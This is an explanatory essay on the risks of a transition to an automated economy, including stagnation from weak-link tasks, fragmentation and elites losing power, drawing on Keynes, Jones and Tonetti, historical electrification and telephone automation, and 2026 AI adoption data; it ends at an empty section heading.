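# Transition risks of moving to an automated economy: stagnation, fragmentation and the loss of existing power structures

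## What is the transition to an automated economy, and how could it go wrong?

An automated economy is one in which machines, including AI systems and robots, do most of the work that people now do for pay. No country has such an economy yet. Much of the interest in it comes from the prospect of abundance, where goods and services are so cheap to produce that the economy could meet most people's material wants. An economy could reach abundance in this sense without distributing the goods widely, and some things could still be scarce. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists what may stay scarce in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most thinking work, including energy, land, minerals, human attention, care and positional goods (things people value because others lack them).

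The transition to an automated economy could go wrong in at least three ways. Growth or automation could stall well short of abundance. The world, or a single society, could split into groups whose fortunes steadily diverge. Or the technology could remove the basis of today's powerful groups' power.

### Keynes's "temporary phase"

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the best-known forecast of abundance, also describes the transition to it. Writing early in the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that people had misread their economic troubles. He said industry was learning to save labour faster than it found new uses for labour, and he called the result "technological unemployment", then an unfamiliar term. He considered this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the leading countries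 would be four to eight times as high, and that people might still work fifteen hours a week, mainly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) checked Keynes's forecast against British data. Output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, so the growth forecast had come true almost two decades early. But men's paid work had fallen only from about 48 hours a week in 1931 to about 35 in 2011, holidays included. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep than his 1931 counterpart, largely because he would live longer and spend more years retired. Saving for that retirement is one reason his working weeks stayed long.

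This does not settle whether the maladjustment ends by itself. Keynes was optimistic about output because capital grows at compound interest and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. Those reasons do not explain how displaced workers find new work, or how people who own no capital come to share in what the machines produce. He did propose spreading the remaining work as widely as possible. He also thought the pace of progress depended on population control, avoiding wars and "civil dissensions", leaving scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving. He expected the rate of saving to look after itself if the other three conditions were met, and he mostly assumed they would be.

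Keynes pictured ever larger groups of people escaping economic necessity. If that process stops partway, some people will have leisure because they are rich and others because nobody will pay them to work, and what he called a phase will have become the normal state of the economy.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

How long such a phase could last depends on what machines can take over. Economists now study this more by task than by job. A job is a bundle of tasks, each of which is a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do.

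In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a dental receptionist spends 15 hours booking and moving appointments, ten on patient records and insurance forms, ten receiving patients, and five on problems such as a frightened child or a double booking. Software that handles the bookings, records and forms would replace 25 of those hours. The job changes but survives, because someone still has to be at the desk to receive patients and deal with problems.

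The outcome depends on the balance of several effects, which Ruan summarises from work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Under the displacement effect, the practice needs fewer paid hours because a machine now does part of the work. The productivity effect raises the need for paid hours, because lower costs let the practice cut its prices and treat more patients, who all need to be received. There may also be a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks for people appear, such as phoning patients who have avoided a check-up for years. Ruan also cites the labour economist David Autor for the point that technology usually changes the bundle of tasks in an occupation and seldom eliminates the occupation. On this account, new work has been important historically, but it does not appear automatically.

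In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave AI models their own regular work, from graphic design to planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. That saves less labour than it seems to, because a person must still find and fix every fault. But a model could already make an acceptable basic chart at the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. This kind of automation happens in jumps, one task at a time, when nobody needs to redo the work, so test scores can rise for a long time before an employer sees any saving.

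### From tool to replacement

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the need for the other, as extra dental chairs raise the need for dentists. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, as online booking replaces a phone call. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is below 1, a scarce input limits total output no matter how plentiful the other becomes.

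Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build their account of the transition on this number. They combine human thinking work H and AI input A into a total S:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β sets the weight of human input and ω sets how replaceable it is, with an elasticity of 1/(1 − ω). With β at one half and H at one unit, an ω of −1 gives an elasticity of one half, and S can never exceed 2 even with unlimited AI. If ω is 1 instead, the two inputs are perfect substitutes and S equals (1 + A)/2, so S grows for as long as AI does and would do so even if human input were zero.

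While AI is only a tool, every essential task needs a person and ω is below zero. AI makes people more productive until the shortage of human thinking limits further gains. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues find that in the long run the labour share settles at a stable level, while the share earned by AI falls to zero because an input in unlimited supply has a low price.

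Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone. Workers move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. Output rises much further than it would with AI as a tool, but the supply of human labour eventually limits it in the same way, and labour's share of income returns to its previous level. Until then, AI owners may receive a large share of income, possibly for a long time.

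Transformative AI can do every economically essential task without people, so output can grow without human work. (Growiec and colleagues define it more strictly in words, as AI that outperforms people at every valuable task, but the weaker condition is enough for their equations.) Physical capital, such as computer chips and robots, then becomes the bottleneck. Labour's share of income falls towards zero and capital's share rises towards one.

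In this model, the long-run labour share is the same whether a tenth or nine tenths of essential tasks are automated, and it disappears only when the last tenth is automated too. This result describes a distant limit, in a framework that deliberately leaves out most detail about markets and what people want. It does not describe what happens to a receptionist who loses 25 hours of work next year. The stages are also not a timetable, since an economy could stay in any of them. Manual work may outlast cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could favour manual workers for a time.

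### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does a great deal of computer work at or near expert level, and it does worst where nobody can quickly check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes office chores such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, and reports a 98 per cent score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an expert five hours, and that by early March the figure was roughly twelve hours, with a wide margin of error. By November it was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, according to press reports collected in *AI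 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR researchers, adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI repeated its office exercise with six models, including the two strongest by its own index, and none met the standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI for work on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is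 one task among many.

AI is still a tool in most jobs, but it has begun to do a few tasks alone. Forecasters disagree about whether those tasks are essential and how many more will follow.

### Stagnation, fragmentation and the loss of power

Stagnation is a lasting halt or marked slowdown in growth or automation well before the economy reaches abundance. It is easy to confuse with delay, in which the economy gets there late. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology. It has uses in most industries, keeps improving, and brings its full benefits only after firms reorganise around it. Delay is normal with such technologies. Growiec and colleagues find AI's economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding. They attribute this mainly to slow adoption and to investments that firms have yet to make, which are causes that weaken over time.

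Lasting stagnation needs a cause that does not weaken over time. One possible cause is a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits what the whole chain of tasks can produce. Others are customers who have lost the wages they used to spend, or a government that is safer without the technology. For some years, stagnation and a temporary lag may look the same in the statistics, with quick technical progress and little growth. Keynes thought his contemporaries had mistaken growing pains for "the rheumatics of old age". Explaining every disappointing year as a lag risks the opposite mistake of treating lasting stagnation as temporary.

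Fragmentation is the division of the world or of one society into groups whose incomes, technology or ways of life move steadily apart. Ordinary inequality, by contrast, can be wide but stable. Suppose one group earns five times as much as another. The ratio stays at five if both incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, but if the richer group's income grows by 6 per cent instead, the ratio passes fifteen within thirty years and keeps rising.

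Fragmentation can occur even when incomes within a group are fairly equal. In one of their more speculative scenarios, Growiec and colleagues describe AI systems that own capital and run their own booming economy alongside a nearly stagnant human one. Inequality among humans may be modest in this scenario, because the division is between the two economies.

The remaining risk concerns elites, groups whose influence over a country's politics, economy or culture is far greater than their numbers would suggest. Power and wealth often go together, but they can have different sources, so automation can take away a group's power without making it poorer. A dockers' union can close a port although its members are not rich, and automatic cranes would end that power without reducing anyone's savings. A landowning family could grow richer by leasing its fields for data centres while losing its influence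 over a district where nobody works for it any more. The loss of power matters more for the transition, because a group that sees it coming has a reason to obstruct the technology, and whoever takes over may be harder to hold to account. The loss need not be a bad thing, and it may be a relief for people whom the old elite treated badly.

### How far earlier machines are a guide

No economy has completed this transition, so nobody can observe its outcome, and models give only limited guidance. Ruan notes that forecasts of growth under advanced AI range widely because economists make different assumptions about how many tasks machines will do, how well they will replace people and how fast firms will adopt them. Earlier technological transitions offer evidence on some of those assumptions. They show how firms, workers and governments behaved when a machine enriched some of them and threatened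 others, which remains relevant because people still run firms and governments.

The comparison is weaker for transformative AI than for partial automation. Past machines left essential tasks to people, so displaced workers could find other work, even if it took time or paid less. According to Growiec and colleagues, transformative AI would differ from any "normal technology" because it could replace people in all essential tasks. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy much as earlier inventions did.

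Unlike the steam engine, AI may also help to design its own successors. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Adoption could still stay slow while the technology advances quickly, because faster invention does not by itself reorganise a hospital or change a licensing law. History is therefore a better guide to adoption, resistance and politics than to what would happen to wages once no essential task needed a person.

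## Can the tasks that machines cannot do hold back the whole economy?

The idea that a few hard-to-automate tasks could slow a whole economy is older than AI. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece by Beethoven as it did when Beethoven wrote it, while a factory worker now produces far more in an hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, as do nursing, teaching and other work that is hard to mechanise, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

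Services that do not improve can slow growth as well as raise prices. Suppose people spend half their money on goods whose production improves by 4 per cent a year and half on services that do not improve. The economy as a whole then improves by 2 per cent a year. If services become more expensive and people keep buying them until they take up 80 per cent of spending, that figure falls to 0.8 per cent, even though the production of goods still improves by 4 per cent a year.

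In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer applied similar logic to the steps of a single production process. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) used the idea to help explain why incomes in the richest countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest. When inputs are complements, a problem at any point in the production chain can cut output substantially. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in 2019. They found that bottlenecks may limit what automation adds to growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

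### The arithmetic of weak links

The most detailed version comes from the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They write total output Y as

Y = Z · (∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and the integral adds up all tasks. Z is everything else that affects productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A person or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper, so the two are substitutes within a task. The tasks themselves are complements.

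When the two tasks are equally important and σ is 0.5, this behaves like the formula of Growiec and colleagues, in which even unlimited AI could not raise the total above 2.

More generally, if tasks worth a share s of output become free and unlimited while all else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, the factor is 1/(1−s).

| Share of output that becomes free | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
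|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work, on a rough guess) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent. The same formula therefore implies both a long wait for large gains and a late surge, and two people who disagree about AI and growth may only be considering different levels of automation. Each gain also happens only once, so if machines took over all cognitive work in a decade, growth would be four or five percentage points a year higher during that decade and would then fall back, unless the machines also sped up research.

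Much depends on σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They used 0.5 in January slides and 0.3 by March. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports a calculation from a related essay by Charles Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 per cent. The calculation assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs, and the formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2.

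The history of computers gives a more direct reason to think σ is below 1. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

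### How fast have machines taken over tasks?

To estimate how long the wait will be, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly automation has moved in the past. No statistical office records this, so they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and judge how much of each task machines did at different dates. On this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 2 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

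In their model, switching a task from a worker to a machine does not itself raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Their March revision gives a higher figure for the economy as a whole. It finds that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. If they had stopped in 1987 instead, the loss in individual industries would have ranged from 20 per cent in computers to 57 per cent in motor vehicles.

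These numbers are fragile because they rely on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in an earlier version of their paper. If the true pace was half that estimate, the smallest gap they can establish between machine and human improvement in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That would remove most of the support for the claim that automation drove past growth.

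### Three long-run paths

The forward-looking part of the model adds a feedback loop in which more output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The eventual outcome depends on the last few tasks.

If a small share of tasks always needs people, growth rises for a long time and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. This is the long-run result of Baumol's disease. If machines eventually do everything, growth in the model accelerates until income becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could do this, so the model no longer describes anything real at that point. On the baseline path, which lies between these two cases, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

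Growth can explode on the baseline path too, although there is always some task that only people can do. When people's share of tasks falls from 20 to 10 per cent, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, so the bottleneck widens even if nobody gets better at anything. Whether this is enough depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

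In this approximation, h is the yearly improvement in human work (0.5 per cent), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output (3 per cent). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7 per cent, roughly the historical pace, Φ is just under 1. It reaches 1 when x is 1.75 per cent. In the January slides, σ was 0.5 and Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded. In the March version, Φ is 0.95 and growth does not explode, though it still rises slowly towards 19 per cent a year in the very long run. A chatbot's estimate of x cannot establish whether Φ is above or below 1.

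The model's results on timing are more consistent. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without acceleration. The three paths look nearly the same for about 75 years. Jones and Tonetti also run a version in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must stay with people. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in 2040 at 13 per cent in the fast version, so these estimates are still changing.

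Balsinde sees a benefit in the delay because it may give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. This assumes that the dangers are delayed too, but Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may arrive early, because breaking a single link can break a chain. An AI system that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before it made people much richer.

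### Programmers and scientists

Software is the best place to look for weak links today, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180.

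The gains shrank at every later stage. With all the tools together, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that users can install). Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that must follow, close to what Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. They also found that new apps became more common across four app marketplaces, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of them.

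A weak link would produce this pattern, but so could other things. A release may contain more than it used to, and the study has no direct measure of quality. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. The flat usage figures could mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people take time to find good ones. Some of the gap may also close as firms reorganise, a delay that economists call the productivity J-curve. An elasticity estimated on tools from 2022 to early 2026 may not hold for an agent that can test and release the program itself.

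In science, the bottleneck is laboratory experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and studied 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. AI has sped up the production of ideas more than the experiments needed to test them, a point Hall (2026) also makes about the study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The backlog is self-reported, so it is weaker evidence than the GitHub records, but it matters more for growth because the fast paths in Jones and Tonetti's model depend on research speeding up.

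Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions, includes scenarios for automating research. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, full use of current AI could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the hours in a research project. That would roughly double output in statistics and computer science, but output would rise 16-fold only if AI did every step. Most of the increase would therefore come only once AI could do the remaining steps, which is the same late surge within a single industry.

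### Checking as the last weak link

Programmers and scientists are both held up partly because somebody has to check what the AI has made. On GitHub, an agent can write a whole set of changes, but a person usually reviews them before they go into the main program. Codreanu and colleagues report substantial demand for ways to verify AI output, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science.

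Checking might outlast other human tasks because the amount of it grows with the machines' output. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, an expert working alone finishes one in eleven hours. If AI does all the writing, the expert can approve eleven reports in the same time. Approving more than that would require faster checking or less of it, because speeding up the AI's writing would not reduce the time the expert spends on each report.

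Both are already happening to some degree. Software can run tests, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. People also accept some output without checking it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after only about a third of requests. They did so more often when the request called for more expertise. Some will have checked the rest by other means, so the true rate of checking is higher. Still, how much people check is partly a choice, and competition will push them to check less. That would ease the bottleneck but leave more mistakes undetected, and such mistakes do the most damage in exactly the kind of economy the weak-link model describes. Where the law requires a doctor's or an engineer's signature, the bottleneck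 could last as long as the law does, however good the machines become.

### Has AI broken the historical trend?

The main objection to Jones and Tonetti's slower forecasts is that they extrapolate from a past rate of automation that no longer applies. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, while the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for the effect to show. Its author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Weak links would remain, but they would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

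This is more a forecast about robots than a criticism of the model. AI is clearly progressing on computer work, but that is perhaps a third of the economy, and the table shows that automating a third alone achieves little. The blog's author infers from progress on cognitive tasks that physical ones will follow, and offers only a few robotics results in support. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning because their early successes came in a 2005 competition, more than twenty years ago. The outlook does change if the bottleneck is energy rather than people, because machines can build power stations but cannot produce experienced nurses. Land is a harder constraint because, as the Conversable Economist notes, AI will not create more of it.

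Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead criticises the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve all machine tasks together, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding back the rest, because that would be the most profitable. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. All of these omissions probably make growth look slower than it would be. Coey admits that extending the model in these ways is much harder than suggesting it.

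In other models, growth explodes when AI automates the production of goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti cite several, including work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020) and by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025). Benjamin Jones (2025) suggests that bottlenecks within research could hold back growth even with this automation. The historical record is another reason for caution. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that rate. Charles Jones allows that such inventions may have kept growth from falling, in which case AI might only do the same.

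### Permanent stagnation or a long delay?

For weak links to cause lasting stagnation, several things have to be true together. Some task must be essential, so that no amount of anything else makes up for a shortage of it. People must have to do that task for good. And they must improve at it only slowly, even with AI to help them. If machines eventually learn the task, or make the people who do it much more productive, what looked like stagnation was a delay. A human share of tasks that keeps shrinking, even at 2 per cent a year, also points to delay. (Whether workers would earn much from the remaining tasks is a separate question, on which Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from accessory work.)

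An economy could become rich even if some tasks always need people. If those tasks are 5 per cent of the total and machines can do the rest without limit, the gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, output rises 20-fold before growth settles at half a per cent a year. At σ = 0.3, it rises only 3.6-fold, less than the gain in British output per person that Crafts found between 1931 and 2011.

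The reason the last tasks stay with people also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, and professional sport. If nobody can build a robot electrician, houses stay scarce. If people prefer to watch human athletes, Baumol's disease may slow measured growth because so much spending goes on tickets, even while food, housing and medicine become as plentiful as anyone could want.

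If AI follows the historical pattern, growth figures will not distinguish these cases soon, because the paths stay close together for most of a century. The pace at which machines take over the tasks people still do is a better early sign. If that pace rose well above 2 per cent a year and stayed there, it would count against the slow forecasts. The fast version is easier to test. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the long-run American rate, so its dates are probably already too early.

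## How long do economies take to reorganise around a new technology?

Even when a machine can do a task well, output may hardly rise for decades. One cause is weak links. Another is that a firm organises the rest of its operations, including its buildings and billing, around the old way of doing the task, and the machine adds little until those change too.

### Factories and the electric motor

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and American factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. According to a passage reprinted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power at the turn of the century. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this slow spread to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

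Much of the reason lay in how factories were built, as Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). A typical steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned metal shafts running the length of every ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In 1895 a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms with a single motor, which let it use water power from a dam upriver but left the factory floor unchanged. Later, firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

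Unit drive made the shafts unnecessary. Factories could have one storey and lighter walls, machines could be arranged in the order of the work, and owners could alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879, on the figures Devine uses, but rose by about half in the 1920s.

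Owners had waited because it did not pay to scrap a factory that still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also credit higher wages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's willingness to let new firms and methods destroy old ones. The forty-year wait therefore resulted partly from the prices, migration and policy of the time, and other technologies need not take as long.

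### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, had the money and knowledge that factory owners who delayed may have lacked, and it made its own equipment. Yet it took far longer than they did to automate a single task, connecting calls, which operators did by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had converted 32 per cent of its network to automatic switching by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and finished in 1978.

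Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the first thirty years of AT&T's delay partly to poor early switches and partly to the many other activities that depended on telephone operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers asked for exchanges by name, which they could not dial until AT&T added letters to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to supply new handsets and directories, rewire or replace its exchanges, teach the public to dial, and get regulators' approval for new prices.

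They show in a small model why a firm in this position might leave the task alone. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with call switching, and its unit cost is

g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·[γ₀ = γᵢ]

Here γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if a person does, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. α is the saving when machines do both. β is the saving when both tasks use the same method, and the bracket equals 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, an activity costs 0.80 when people do everything, 0.85 when only the switching is automated, and 0.50 when both tasks are. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating the switching alone loses money, even if the machine is free. The firm must therefore change everything or nothing, and changing everything requires a large investment.

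The remaining sixty years were due more to small towns. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections between them, or about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Automatic switching therefore saved the most in big cities. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with only 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. The state-run telephone services of Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one, so AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly may not explain its slowness.

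The change was sudden for the telephone operators themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared smaller cities that switched to dial telephones with similar ones that did not. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched. Ten years later, women who had been operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be in that job than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those who did work had more often moved to lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those who entered before it, mostly because offices hired more secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. It also depended on growing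 demand for office work, which is now among the work AI does best.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics that economists use to judge whether a technology is working. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that total factor productivity leaves out part of what firms produce while they reorganise. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology puts labour and money into new procedures, training and software. Much of this spending creates lasting value that the national accounts do not record as output.

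Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces goods worth 10 million dollars a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesigning how it works, and output falls to 9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although those ten people are building something useful. They then return to their old jobs, and the new system raises output to 12 million. Measured productivity jumps by a third, which overstates the gain because part of the extra output is a return on two years of uncounted investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

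Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, some of the difference may be the value of its procedures and trained staff. After correcting for investment of this kind, mostly linked to software, they put American productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, far less than the acceleration of the 1920s. The method may overstate the investment, since share prices can also be high because investors are too optimistic or because a firm faces little competition.

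The J-curve gives a reason to expect low productivity at first, but low productivity does not show that a rise will follow, because the first two years in the example would have looked the same if the redesign had failed.

### Where AI adoption stands

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI use in producing goods and services to its use in any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent around the end of September 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7 per cent (Willison,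 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with payments data from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

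| Source of the count | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | A US business used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A US business in its data paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

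Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, while most American businesses are small. None of these counts measures how much a firm has changed. A similar count in 1895 would have recorded the Taftville mill as fully electrified, regardless of how much its operations had changed.

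The effects of AI are much smaller than the adoption figures suggest. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Most of them use AI themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census survey, 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment. In McKinsey's surveys, nearly all companies now use AI, but the share that see any effect on profit has stayed flat.

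AI companies, by contrast, use AI to write most of their code, but they had unusual advantages. Their product is software, which they can test automatically, their staff know what the models can do, and few of them had decades-old procedures to replace. They show how far a firm can reorganise within a few years without most of the obstacles AT&T faced.

### Can AI agents do the reorganising?

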